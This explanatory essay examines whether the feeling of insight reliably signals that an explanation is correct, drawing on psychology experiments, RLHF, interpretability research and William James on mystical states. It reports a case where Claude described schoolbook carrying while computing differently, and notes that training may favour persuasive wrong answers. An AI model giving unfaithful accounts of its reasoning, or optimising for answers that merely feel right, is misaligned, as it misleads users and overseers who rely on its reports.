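# The feeling of insight as an unreliable signal when humans judge AI explanations

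## What is the feeling of insight, and what is it asked to judge?

The feeling of insight, which psychologists also call the aha experience, is the sudden, pleasant and confident sense that a solution or an idea has become clear. It tends to convince people that the idea is right, so they stop looking for other answers or repeat the idea to somebody else. How far the feeling deserves this trust is an old question about human problem solving, and now also a practical one about artificial intelligence. AI systems write fluent explanations of almost anything, and people's reactions to those explanations partly determine whether they believe the systems and how they train and check them.

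In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot whether a wing with a completely flat cross-section could hold up an aeroplane. The chatbot says no. It explains that a normal wing is curved on top, so air going over it has further to travel than air going underneath. The two streams have to meet again at the back edge, so the upper one must move faster. Faster air has lower pressure, and the higher pressure below pushes the wing up. Neither side of a flat wing is longer, so it has no lift. The woman had never known why wings were curved, and now she feels that she understands. She accepts the answer, but it is wrong. A flat plate tilted slightly into the wind does produce lift, which is how paper aeroplanes glide. The two streams don't have to meet, either. When a wing is producing lift, the air going over the top reaches the back edge first.

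She had a false insight, which is a feeling of insight that accompanies an incorrect solution or idea. She felt that its parts fit together, and she took that feeling as evidence that the explanation was right about wings. Taking a feeling caused by one thing as evidence about another is called misattribution.

### The feeling and its relatives

Researchers describe the feeling of insight in broadly similar terms. *How Difficult Was It?* lists surprise, suddenness, positive feeling and certainty that the solution is correct. *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* adds ease, and points out that the pleasure is not pride in having solved the problem, because it comes before the person has assessed the solution. A person can therefore feel confident before checking the solution. The psychologist Graham Wallas allowed for this in his four phases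 of insightful problem solving. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving’s (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, list these as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. The aha experience belongs to illumination, and verification is a separate phase that follows it.

The feeling should also be distinguished from the thinking it accompanies. Schwartz and Cleary give the example of a gardener who must plant four trees so that each is the same distance from all the others. This is impossible on flat ground, so the solver has to picture the fourth tree on a small hill. Gestalt psychologists called such a change in how a person represents a problem restructuring, and they took the aha experience to be what restructuring feels like. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, doubt that the two are so closely linked. In their view, people who report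 an aha are judging their own thinking, and they base that judgement on whatever cues are available. Restructuring may supply some of the cues, but so may the speed of the answer or the pleasure of having one. Schwartz and Cleary likewise hold that one process may solve the problem while another produces the feeling, in which case the two may not always occur together.

The sense of understanding is the feeling that one grasps how or why something works, whether or not one does. It need not be sudden or even noticeable. A person can feel for years that they understand how a zip works without ever having had a moment of insight about it. Often, though, a sense of understanding begins with a feeling of insight, as it did for the woman and her wing.

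A similar but stranger feeling is what William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, called the noetic quality in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902): the sense, in some altered states, of having been shown a truth. The woman could repeat the explanation that convinced her, so a friend could find the mistake in it. But someone coming out of a mystical state may be certain of having seen something profound and yet be unable to say what it was, so there may be nothing definite to test.

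### The answer, and what caused it

An AI's explanation usually comes with an answer, and either can be wrong without the other. A correct answer is true or solves the task, and a faithful explanation reflects what caused the AI's output. The woman was won over by a third property, plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this holds regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms to draw a similar contrast between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant, simple and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true.

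Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a real case in which the company's AI model, Claude, gave a correct answer with an unfaithful explanation. Claude added 36 and 59 by combining two paths of computation, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Its explanations are sometimes faithful, though. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64, was also represented inside the model.

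For the opposite failure, suppose also that engineers traced the chatbot's computation in the wing example and found that it really had gone from "the two streams must meet" to "no lift". The answer would be just as wrong, but the explanation would be perfectly faithful. It would also be quite useful, since anyone who knew some aerodynamics could see exactly where the reasoning went wrong.

How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what someone wants from it. A person who only needs the sum loses nothing by hearing about the carried 1, because carrying is a valid way to reach 95 and anyone can check it. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly argues that the reasoning text many models write before they answer may set out a valid path to the solution without being the computation the model performed. The difference is serious in a courtroom. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*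 gives the hypothetical example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and believes that this reason produced the prediction. If something else produced it, the judge is relying on a factor that nobody has examined.

The two properties also differ in how easily people can check them. People can settle the question about wings with a paper aeroplane, but they have no equally simple test of whether an explanation is faithful, because nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its decisions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

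### Who does the judging

The largest group of judges is ordinary users. The most exposed are people with enough background to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer, the group Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Users may not be reading the model's own working. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide the reasoning text and show a summary written by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing". Some users also bring questions that have no answer key. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes people who take a personal problem to a chatbot, receive it back as a well-ordered story, and feel that they now really understand it. It warns that they may make important decisions based on that feeling and see no need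 to ask anyone else.

Raters are people whom developers ask to compare a model's outputs so that the comparisons can steer its training. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters, or a model imitating them, score highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) lays out the steps. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r, such that

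probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the original model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is there largely to save money, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, since people are too expensive to consult about every response. So a rater's reaction to one pair of answers ends up shaping many answers that no rater will ever see. The formula contains no term for truth. Truth enters only so far as raters notice it and prefer it, and if they also prefer whatever feels illuminating, the reward model can learn that too.

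Interpretability researchers, by contrast, try to find out what goes on inside a model. To turn input into output, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a person who looks at them. An interpretability tool describes what happens inside an AI model in terms people can follow. Some tools pick out patterns of activation that seem to stand for a concept, or map how such patterns influence one another. In 2025 Anthropic reported that understanding one of these maps took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations directly into sentences, which are far easier to read but can be wrong. Sometimes they mention details that were never in the text the model was processing, which a researcher can catch by looking at the text. Errors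 about the model's internal reasoning are harder to catch. Such readings now matter in practice. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved towards safety work with early benefits, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

### How to score a feeling

Suppose someone records which of many ideas came with a feeling of insight, and later learns which were right. The hit rate is the share of right ideas that came with the feeling, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong ideas that did. For a judge who accepts whatever feels clear, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate, or how many times as often the feeling occurs with right ideas as with wrong ones. The base rate is the share of all the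 ideas that were right.

Take invented figures. The feeling follows 80% of right ideas and 40% of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2. To apply it, turn the base rate into odds and multiply:

odds of being right, given the feeling = likelihood ratio × odds of being right beforehand

An idea with a 50% chance of being right has odds of 1 to 1, and the feeling of insight doubles them to 2 to 1, or 67%. An idea with a 5% chance has odds of 1 to 19, which the feeling doubles to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Of 1,000 such ideas, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. The feeling follows 40 of the right ones and 380 of the wrong ones, so 40 of the 420 ideas that produce it are right. To bring a 5% idea up to even odds, the feeling would need a likelihood ratio of 19, which at the same 80% hit rate means a false positive rate of about 4%.

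A high hit rate alone doesn't make the feeling of insight informative. Someone who finds every explanation illuminating has a hit rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the feeling doesn't change the odds that an explanation is right. Clearer writing can even make the feeling less informative. If it raised the hit rate from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate from 40% to 60%, readers would accept more right answers and feel more confident, but the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1.5.

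The base rate also affects how to read published figures. Palod and colleagues measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the example above, a person who accepts whatever feels clear has false trust of 33% when half the ideas are right and about 90% when one in twenty is. The false positive rate is 40% in both cases, and the feeling is an equally good signal. A feeling's likelihood ratio also depends on what it is used to judge. The feeling might be a fair guide to whether an answer is correct but useless for judging whether the explanation is faithful, as it would be for anyone satisfied by Claude's account of carrying the 1.

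### Finding a solution and being given one

Most research on the feeling of insight deals with solutions that people find for themselves, but the woman who asked about wings was given a finished explanation. Someone who solves the problem of the four trees has probably tried several layouts and seen them fail, so the layout that finally feels right has already had to meet conditions she knows well. A reader may have done none of that work. Her feeling of ease may come only from the writing, and she sees only the facts that the explanation includes; the one about wings, for example, did not mention paper aeroplanes.

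Still, people don't have to solve a problem unaided to get the feeling. According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, Karl Bühler, the psychologist who coined the term "aha experience", used it to mean the sudden understanding of a foreign idea or sentence. Wiley and Miller note that people also report ahas when they fail to solve a problem and are then shown the answer. If the source is good, the base rate of correct answers may be far higher than for people's own guesses.

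These numbers may not apply to AI explanations. A likelihood ratio that researchers measure on word puzzles depends on those puzzles and on the wrong answers that people happen to think of while solving them. Nobody selected those wrong answers for being persuasive. If training favours AI answers that people find convincing, the wrong answers that remain will tend to be ones that feel right, and their false positive rate could be much higher.

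## How often is the feeling of insight right, and what makes it wrong?

When people solve puzzles for themselves in a laboratory, answers that come with a feeling of insight are right more often than answers that come without one. Psychologists have found this with anagrams, word associations, picture puzzles and magic tricks. They have also induced the feeling for wrong answers, and used it to increase people's belief in unrelated statements. Little of this research concerns answers that someone else supplied.

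### The case for trusting it

Psychologist Carola Salvi set out to test the popular faith in insights, which she thought might be a fallacy because people tend to report the insights that worked and neglect the ones that didn't (Drexel University, *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*). In four experiments, she and her colleagues gave college students timed puzzles such as anagrams and rebuses, according to Scientific American. The students reported whether they had worked out each answer step by step or it had sprung to mind. *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answers that sprang to mind were more accurate on average than the step-by-step ones in every experiment.

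Their explanation is that an insight arrives complete or not at all, whereas someone working step by step can turn a half-finished line of thought into a guess when time runs short. The errors fit this explanation, since analytic solving produced more wrong answers, relative to timeouts, than insight did. But if this explanation is right, some of insight's advantage in accuracy comes from poor guesses among the analytic answers. The feeling of insight may mark answers that people have finished working out, which can still be wrong.

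The feeling of insight was less reliable in a study of magic tricks. Danek and Wiley (2017), in *What about False Insights?*, showed 70 students short films of 37 tricks and asked them to work out how the magician did each one. As soon as they had a solution, and before typing it in, the students rated from 0 to 100 whether they had had an aha moment. They never learned whether they were right. Of the 1,778 solutions in the analysis, 654 were correct, including some that differed from the magician's real method but were plausible. Correct solutions averaged 66.5 on the aha scale and incorrect ones 52.3, but 417 of the 1,124 incorrect solutions (37%) scored above the average for correct ones.

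If a "strong" aha means one above that average, its false positive rate is 37%. Danek and Wiley don't give the hit rate, but roughly half of the correct solutions would normally lie above that average, which would make the likelihood ratio about 50/37, or 1.4. A strong aha would then raise the chance that a solution was right from 37% to about 44%. A student who trusted only the solutions with a strong aha would have been wrong more often than right, unless nearly two thirds of the correct solutions lay above the average.

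An older experiment by Janet Metcalfe, which Danek and Wiley describe, points to a similar figure for suddenness alone. Metcalfe repeatedly asked people how close they felt to a solution as they worked. Their ratings jumped suddenly before 76% of correct solutions and 52% of incorrect ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

The feeling of insight is a better signal of correctness with anagrams. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), participants had 15 seconds to unscramble each word. The first sample solved 37% of the anagrams and reported an aha on 36% of trials. Solved anagrams with an aha made up 23% of all trials, which leaves 13% for unsolved anagrams with an aha. The hit rate is therefore 23/37, or 62%, the false positive rate is 13/63, or 21%, and the likelihood ratio is about 3.0. In a second sample of the same size, the ratio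 is about 2.3. Both ratios are probably somewhat too high, because "unsolved" includes trials on which time ran out, and people seldom have an insight about an answer they don't have.

Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues argue in *Moment of (Perceived) Truth* that all such figures should be treated with caution, because researchers developed the classic "insight problems" to produce an aha when solved correctly. A strong link between ahas and correct answers on those problems is therefore partly a result of how researchers chose them. Webb and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether the link extends to the political, philosophical and religious insights people have outside the laboratory.

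False insights feel different from correct ones on average. In the magic study, students rated the moment of solution as more pleasant (66 against 57), more sudden (56 against 47) and more certain (71 against 56) when they were right. Pleasure, suddenness and certainty went with a strong aha for both correct and incorrect solutions, while relief did so reliably only for correct solutions and surprise only for incorrect ones. But nobody could use these differences as a test, because the ratings for right and wrong solutions overlap heavily. Even for correct solutions, ten more points of relief went with only about one more point of aha.

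### Why the feeling is often right

One explanation is that the feeling of insight results from a check people make without noticing. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) suggest that people rely on insight as a "fast and frugal substitute" for reviewing the evidence, which they call the Eureka heuristic. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) propose how it works. While a person is stuck, unconscious processes combine information and test possible solutions against what the person already knows. A solution that passes enters awareness with a feeling of insight, which draws attention to the idea and encourages the person to act on it without a slower check. This works well when the person's knowledge is sound, but if it contains misinformation or a false memory, ideas that fit the mistake are more likely to feel like insights.

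Laukkonen and colleagues restate the heuristic in terms of active inference, a theory on which higher levels of the brain constantly predict the activity of lower ones. When lower levels working on a problem outside awareness produce a valuable new idea, it passes upward and the person suddenly becomes conscious of it. The feeling of insight is an estimate, based on what the person already believes, of the idea's "precision", the theory's term for how much confidence a signal deserves. Higher levels then combine the idea with the feeling and infer that the idea is probably good.

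In both versions, the hidden check compares an idea with the person's beliefs, and only indirectly with the world. The woman who learned about wings from a chatbot probably knew nothing that conflicted with its explanation, so the explanation would have passed this check.

Wiley and Miller think people infer an aha from cues, so their account doesn't need a hidden check. They compare aha ratings with people's predictions of whether they will remember a pair of words tomorrow, which depend on cues like how easily the words come to mind. Relying on such cues works fairly well for memory, because things that come to mind easily now are often easy to recall later. It works much less well when people judge whether they have understood a text, and Wiley and Miller point out that an aha resembles a judgement of understanding.

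One study tested the Gestalt idea that aha moments come from restructuring the problem. It gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving only three coins. The students typed in the first move they thought of, worked for up to three minutes, and rated from 1 to 5 how much their solution felt like an aha moment. If aha moments came from restructuring, students who started wrongly and then found the answer should have given the highest ratings. Instead, ratings were highest when the first move was already correct. On the two matchstick puzzles, correct answers that followed a wrong start felt no more like aha moments than incorrect answers did.

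Correct answers still got higher ratings overall on all four puzzles, by about 0.4 points on one and 1.35 on two others. So the feeling was related to correctness even though it apparently didn't come from restructuring. The test is limited because few students recovered from a wrong start (only 12 on the coin puzzle), and Wiley and Miller concede that some may have restructured the problem before they typed anything.

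The magic trick results offer some support for the cue account. Students took an average of 36 seconds to find correct explanations and 42 to find incorrect ones, and they tended to give high aha ratings to solutions that came quickly. Danek and Wiley suggest that students may have misused speed as a cue when a wrong solution came quickly. The relevant cue may be unexpected ease. In *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) had 160 people rate the difficulty of rebus puzzles after five seconds and again after solving them. Stronger aha experiences went with larger drops in rated difficulty.

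Laukkonen and colleagues object that ease can't be the full explanation, because ahas affected their participants' beliefs even among anagrams that everyone in the comparison had solved. This is a fair objection to treating success as the only cue. But some solved anagrams come more easily than others, and Wiley and Miller also count pleasure as a cue, so the objection doesn't refute their account.

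The two accounts make similar predictions about ordinary puzzles, since right answers tend to come faster and to fit what people know. They differ more when someone has made a wrong answer easy to reach. If ease is enough to cause the feeling of insight, good presentation could produce it without any hidden check.

### How to produce a false insight

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) used the False Insight Anagram Task to make wrong answers come to mind easily. To participants, the task looks like a memory test with some anagrams in the middle.

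In one trial, the participant studies ten words on a common theme, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", while a computer voice reads them out. Four anagrams follow in random order. One is of a word from the list, one is of a word that fits the theme but was not on the list, and one is of a random word. The fourth is meant to mislead. Its letters spell "endanger", but the experimenters have arranged them to look as much as possible like "gardener", which has the same letters except for an R in place of an N. With gardening in mind, many people see "gardener" at once.

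When the participant presses the space bar, the anagram disappears, so they have to type the answer without checking it against the letters. They then report whether they had an aha moment and how strong it was, from 1 to 10. At the end of the trial, they recall as many words from the list as they can.

Across 150 students, the trap produced a false insight on 37% of trials, compared with 7% to 9% for the other kinds of anagram. This was partly because students got more of the traps wrong, but their wrong answers to traps were also more likely to feel right. Students failed to solve 73% of the traps in one set of words and 96% in the other. They had an aha on between four and five in ten of those failures, compared with about one in six or seven for random words. False insights felt only slightly weaker than true ones, at 5.8 against 6.1 out of 10.

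A second experiment, with 150 people online, tested the themed list and the misleading letters separately and together. False insights occurred on 24% of trap trials when participants had studied a themed list and the letters resembled the tempting word. The rate was 12% with the themed list but randomly scrambled letters, 7% with the misleading letters but an unrelated list, and 9% with neither. Neither factor had much effect alone, but false insights were much more common when people already had an idea in mind and then saw something that looked like a match for it.

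Grimmer and colleagues take this as support for the Eureka heuristic, because they had corrupted what participants knew and the feeling of insight changed accordingly. Wiley and Miller could explain the result just as well, since a themed list also makes the tempting word come to mind more easily.

Warning people about the trick helps very little. In *The illusion of insight*, Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) ran the task with 255 participants and warned some of them. A simple warning did not reduce false insights, and a detailed explanation of how the task would deceive participants reduced them only slightly. This suggests that a general notice such as "this answer may contain mistakes" may not protect readers, although readers, unlike these participants, usually have text that stays on the screen. The task also doesn't seem to fool only a particular type of person. *Thinking style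 and psychosis proneness do not predict false insights* (2022) found no link between false insights and either trait.

People may also be slower to give up a wrong answer that came with an aha. In the rebus study by Moroshkina and colleagues, participants saw the correct solution after each puzzle and marked their own answer as right or wrong. In 269 trials they marked a wrong answer as right. They had earlier given those answers an average aha rating of 3.29 out of 7, compared with 2.44 for the wrong answers they admitted were wrong. Moroshkina and colleagues describe the participants as refusing to accept their errors, but some of these answers may have been near misses, which would both feel better than a wild guess and be easier to count as correct.

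### Belief in something the solver never worked out

The feeling of insight from solving a puzzle can also affect belief in a claim that the puzzle has no bearing on. In *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), 300 participants judged whether factual claims were true, and in some of the claims they first had to unscramble a word. Webb and colleagues give the example "kgraaoosn keep growing until they die". Unscrambling "kangaroos" gives no evidence about how kangaroos grow, but people believed a claim more after solving its anagram. According to McGuinness and colleagues, this held whether the claim was true or false. The effect was larger when the anagram had produced an aha, with d = 0.629 in *The dark side of Eureka*, or about six tenths of a standard deviation.

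Laukkonen and colleagues then tried the method on claims that are hard to prove. Participants saw an incomplete sentence, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the missing word scrambled below it as "oinliusl". When they answered or time ran out, the whole sentence appeared and they rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). After rating it, they reported whether they had had an aha moment. Sentences with an aha moment averaged 7.21, compared with 6.35 for those without one. In the second sample, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52. The difference was about as large when the comparison included only solved anagrams. The effect was modest, less than one point on a 12-point scale, and well below the size found for factual claims.

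The experimenters could not control who had an aha, so believing a claim may have caused the aha, rather than the reverse. Someone who already thinks free will is an illusion, for example, may find the sentence easier to complete and have an aha for that reason. A further experiment addressed this by separating the puzzle from the claim. One group solved the anagram with the incomplete sentence in view, as before. Another group solved it without the sentence, waited ten seconds, and then saw the claim. With the sentence in view, the average rating was 7.54 for claims with an aha and 6.60 for those without one. After the delay, the averages were 6.20 and 6.02, and the aha made no reliable difference.

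Across all anagrams, an aha had a significantly larger effect with the sentence in view than after the delay. Among correctly solved anagrams, this difference was not significant (p = 0.32). The aha had a reliable effect in only one group, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differed. This gap matters because looking only at solved anagrams separates the aha from the satisfaction of having solved something. The delay also removed the sentence as a clue to the word, so even a clear difference between the groups would have been compatible with belief producing the aha.

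Laukkonen and colleagues reply that the claims people found most believable produced ahas at about the same rate as the least believable ones. This makes it less likely that believing a claim causes the aha, although that could still happen in individual people with strong opinions. Misattribution is the more natural reading of the experiments, but they don't quite prove it.

Persuaders could use this effect. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, points to advertisements built around a small riddle that takes a moment to solve. Webb and colleagues imagine a charismatic speaker who prompts moments of insight throughout a speech so that the rest seems truer too. A written explanation could have the same effect by accident, if one neat and correct step makes the reader more willing to believe the next.

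### Puzzles with one answer and ideas with many

Most of these experiments used puzzles with a single correct answer. McGuinness and colleagues asked whether the feeling of insight is equally informative when a problem has no single correct answer. They first reanalysed diaries from 53 professional writers and 45 professional physicists. Every evening for two weeks, the participants reported their most creative idea of the day, said whether it had felt like an aha moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, they rated the same ideas again.

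| | Rating on the day | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, aha ideas | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, aha ideas | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

After six months, the writers rated their aha ideas lower than they had on the day, while ratings for every other group of ideas rose. The writers had first rated aha ideas 1.12 points above their other ideas, but six months later the gap was only 0.26. For the physicists it shrank much less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues call the writers' early overestimate the "Aha! glow". They suggest that physicists often work on problems with one solution, which they can check against theory or calculation, whereas writers have no such standard on the day they have an idea.

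All of these figures are self-ratings, and nobody else judged the ideas. The diaries therefore show that the writers changed their minds, but not whether their later opinions were better. Unusually high ratings also tend to fall when people rate the same thing again, and the writers' aha ideas started with the highest ratings. The two professions differed in other ways too. Of the 45 physicists, 37 were men, and the writers were about 15 years older on average.

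A laboratory study removed some of these problems by giving both kinds of task to the same 100 people. For the task with one answer, they saw three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and had to find a fourth that goes with each ("cheese"). For the open-ended task, they thought of five creative uses each for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After every response, they rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. They also rated their confidence in each word and the creativity of each use. Two judges independently rated the uses.

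On the word puzzles, each extra point of insight nearly doubled the odds that an answer was correct. On the creative task, each extra point went with a rise of 0.27 in people's ratings of their own ideas, on a five-point scale, but only 0.08 in the judges' ratings. McGuinness and colleagues had predicted no link with the judges' ratings, so the link was stronger than they expected. Insight was still a much weaker guide on the creative task, where its average correlation with performance within each person was 0.16, compared with 0.59 on the word puzzles. People who generally had stronger insights also rated their own ideas higher, but the judges did not rate those people's ideas higher.

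The contrast is probably real, but its size is partly due to the tasks. Participants who couldn't solve a word puzzle were told to write down their best guess. They presumably knew when they were guessing and gave those answers low insight ratings, which would make the feeling look very accurate. Creativity is also harder to score than a word puzzle, and imperfect scores weaken any correlation.

McGuinness and colleagues think the glow may still be useful. Participants in the diary study felt more inspired on days with an aha than on days without one (3.34 versus 2.95 on a five-point scale), and a writer may need some overconfidence to finish a book. The data can't establish that the ahas caused the inspiration. This benefit is also of little use to someone who only has to decide whether to accept an idea, not develop it.

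How often the feeling of insight is right seems to depend on how much the problem allows the solver to check. Anyone who thinks of "cheese" can see immediately whether it goes with all three words. There may also be a true explanation of why a company failed or why a friend has stopped calling, but the listener often can't test a proposed explanation on the spot. In that respect, such an explanation is more like the writer's evening idea than a word puzzle.

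### When somebody else supplies the answer

People can feel a strong aha when they see an answer they didn't find themselves. Moroshkina and colleagues told participants that the feeling could also come from seeing a solution, as an "Oh, exactly!", and asked them to rate it whenever they failed a puzzle and then saw the answer. The ratings averaged 4.59 out of 7 after a wrong attempt and 4.47 after no attempt, compared with 3.67 for correct solutions that participants found themselves.

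Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, review an earlier study in which people instead had stronger ahas about solutions they had generated than about ones they were given. Supplied answers in that study produced stronger ahas when people had spent longer on the problem first. The choice of puzzles may explain the conflict. In the rebus study, people were given answers to puzzles they had failed to solve. They solved the others in seven seconds on average, and many of those may have been too easy to produce a strong aha. If the time spent on a problem matters, someone who asks a question and gets an immediate answer might have a weaker aha than someone who has puzzled over it for a week.

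Webb and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber gave people an anagram or a mathematical problem and then showed them a solution after a shorter or longer interval. People judged the solutions more truthful when they appeared sooner, even though the experimenters chose the interval and it was unrelated to whether a solution was right.

An aha about a supplied answer can also change how hard people remember a problem being. When participants in the rebus study gave no answer, a stronger aha on seeing the solution went with a slightly larger drop in how difficult they rated the puzzle. Moroshkina and colleagues had found a similar pattern before and compared it to the feeling that "I knew it all along". People who feel this way may see little reason to check the answer, since it now seems like something they could have worked out.

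Moroshkina and colleagues showed their participants only correct solutions. The participants' ratings therefore measure how strongly people respond to right answers from somebody else, but give no false positive rate for wrong ones. To measure that rate, researchers have to show people convincing wrong answers.

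## What do drugs and meditation show about the feeling of certain knowledge?

Drugs can produce a feeling of insight in people who aren't solving a puzzle or reading an explanation. Nitrous oxide, the laughing gas dentists use, makes some people certain that they have grasped the deepest truth there is. Meditation can bring on a similar certainty. These insights are closer to solutions people find themselves than to explanations they are given, because nobody else supplies the answer. But often these people weren't working on a problem and had no conditions that an answer needed to meet.

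### James and the laughing gas

In *Lectures XVI and XVII* of *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, William James names two marks that make a state of mind mystical. One is ineffability, meaning that the person can't put the experience into words. The other is the noetic quality, meaning that mystical states resemble emotions but also seem to the people who have them to be "states of knowledge". James adds that they usually keep "a curious sense of authority" afterwards. *Knowing and being known* applies his description to what people report after taking psychedelic drugs.

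James thought that mild versions were common. A person hears a familiar saying and suddenly feels that they never understood it before. Martin Luther already knew the line of the Creed "I believe in the forgiveness of sins", but when a fellow monk recited it, the words seemed to mean more, and he saw the whole of Scripture in a new light.

Nitrous oxide had a much stronger effect. James tried it himself and, while intoxicated, filled sheet after sheet with phrases such as "What's mistake but a kind of take?" and "What's nausea but a kind of -ausea?" In the most coherent sentence, he wrote that the only differences are "differences of degree between different degrees of difference and no difference". He admitted that a sober reader would find the phrases meaningless. But as he wrote them, he felt they proved that all opposites are one and that Hegel, a philosopher he had always opposed, was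 right.

Every idea he had seemed to confirm this truth. If the gas makes every idea feel like a revelation, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help him tell which ideas are true.

When James looked for what his examples had in common, he found that each pair of opposites belonged to some broader kind, as "sober" and "drunk" are both conditions a person can be in. This is true, but he regarded it as a very old and ordinary point, even though the gas had made him feel enormously certain of it. When he kept inhaling until he began to feel sick, the rapture turned to horror, and the same unity of all things looked like a fate that made everything pointless.

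So a chemical can make people feel far more certain than what they have learned justifies, and certainty alone is weak evidence that they have understood something. This doesn't discredit every feeling of insight, just as seeing stars after a blow to the head is no reason to doubt the stars we see at night. The gas's effect should worry a sober person more if ordinary causes, such as tiredness or a good mood, often have a similar effect, and if the person can't tell when they do.

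James's own case suggests that people can't always tell whether an insight was real, even afterwards. Some twenty years later he still felt that his vision "must mean something", and he knew several people who still believed that nitrous oxide had given them a genuine revelation. The writer J. A. Symonds, whom James quotes, was certain under chloroform that he was in the presence of God. He woke in despair, believing that the experience had been an illusion produced by his brain, but he kept wondering whether it had been real.

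### Meditation and the teacher's test

The poet Tennyson reached a comparable state without drugs. From boyhood he often fell into a "waking trance" by silently repeating his own name until his sense of being a separate person dissolved. Many people also meditate by silently repeating a word. According to one of James's footnotes, Tennyson insisted that there was "no delusion in the matter".

Experienced meditators can sound as sure as people who have taken psychedelics. Jylkkä (2024), in *Naturalism and the hard problem of mysticism in psychedelic science*, quotes the Zen master Huangbo, who taught that nothing exists except the "One Mind". Jylkkä pairs this with an account by Walter Pahnke, an early psychedelic researcher, who saw a white light on LSD and called it "absolutely self validating".

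Insight in Buddhist meditation often has more definite content than James's notes did. Students learn to notice that sensations and thoughts keep changing, and that none of them seems to be a lasting self. They can check some of this as they sit, for example by watching closely whether an itch stays the same, but nobody can check in this way whether the whole universe is One Mind.

Contemplative traditions have long recognised that students can feel certain and be wrong. In Rinzai Zen, students work on a koan, a question or story that ordinary reasoning doesn't resolve, and present their response to the teacher in private. The teacher may reject it many times, however sure the student feels. The *Visuddhimagga*, a Buddhist manual from fifth-century Sri Lanka, warns that bright lights, rapture and a sense of sharp understanding can convince meditators that they have reached a stage of awakening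 when they haven't. It tells of an elder who had believed for sixty years that he was fully awakened. A younger monk asked him to conjure up a charging elephant through concentration. The elder did so, was frightened and jumped up to run away. He then realised he had been wrong, because a fully awakened person would have felt no fear.

The younger monk ignored the elder's certainty and looked for something that real awakening should have changed. This is a sensible way to test a claim about a person. It works less well for claims about the universe, because a teacher who approves a student's insight mainly confirms that it agrees with the tradition.

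Mystical traditions reach contradictory conclusions. James notes that mysticism supports a philosophy of two basic realities in the Sankhya school of Hindu thought but only one in the Vedanta school. At least one of two contradictory convictions must be false, so we know the feeling of insight can mislead even if we can't tell which is false. James argues that mystics seem to agree more than they do partly because religious schools preserved the cases that fitted. He adds that people with paranoid delusions have the same sense of enormous significance, but the meanings they find are dreadful. He concludes that mystical states may have authority over the people who have them, but that outsiders have no duty to accept the ideas that come from them, which "must be sifted and tested" like any others.

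### How psychedelics might produce false insights

James described what nitrous oxide did to his judgement but couldn't explain how. Recent theories concern the classic psychedelics, which include LSD, DMT and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms. These drugs work mainly by stimulating one type of serotonin receptor in the brain, so the theories may not apply to nitrous oxide. *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics* (McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues, 2024) combines research on psychedelics with the laboratory work on false insights in a model with roughly three steps.

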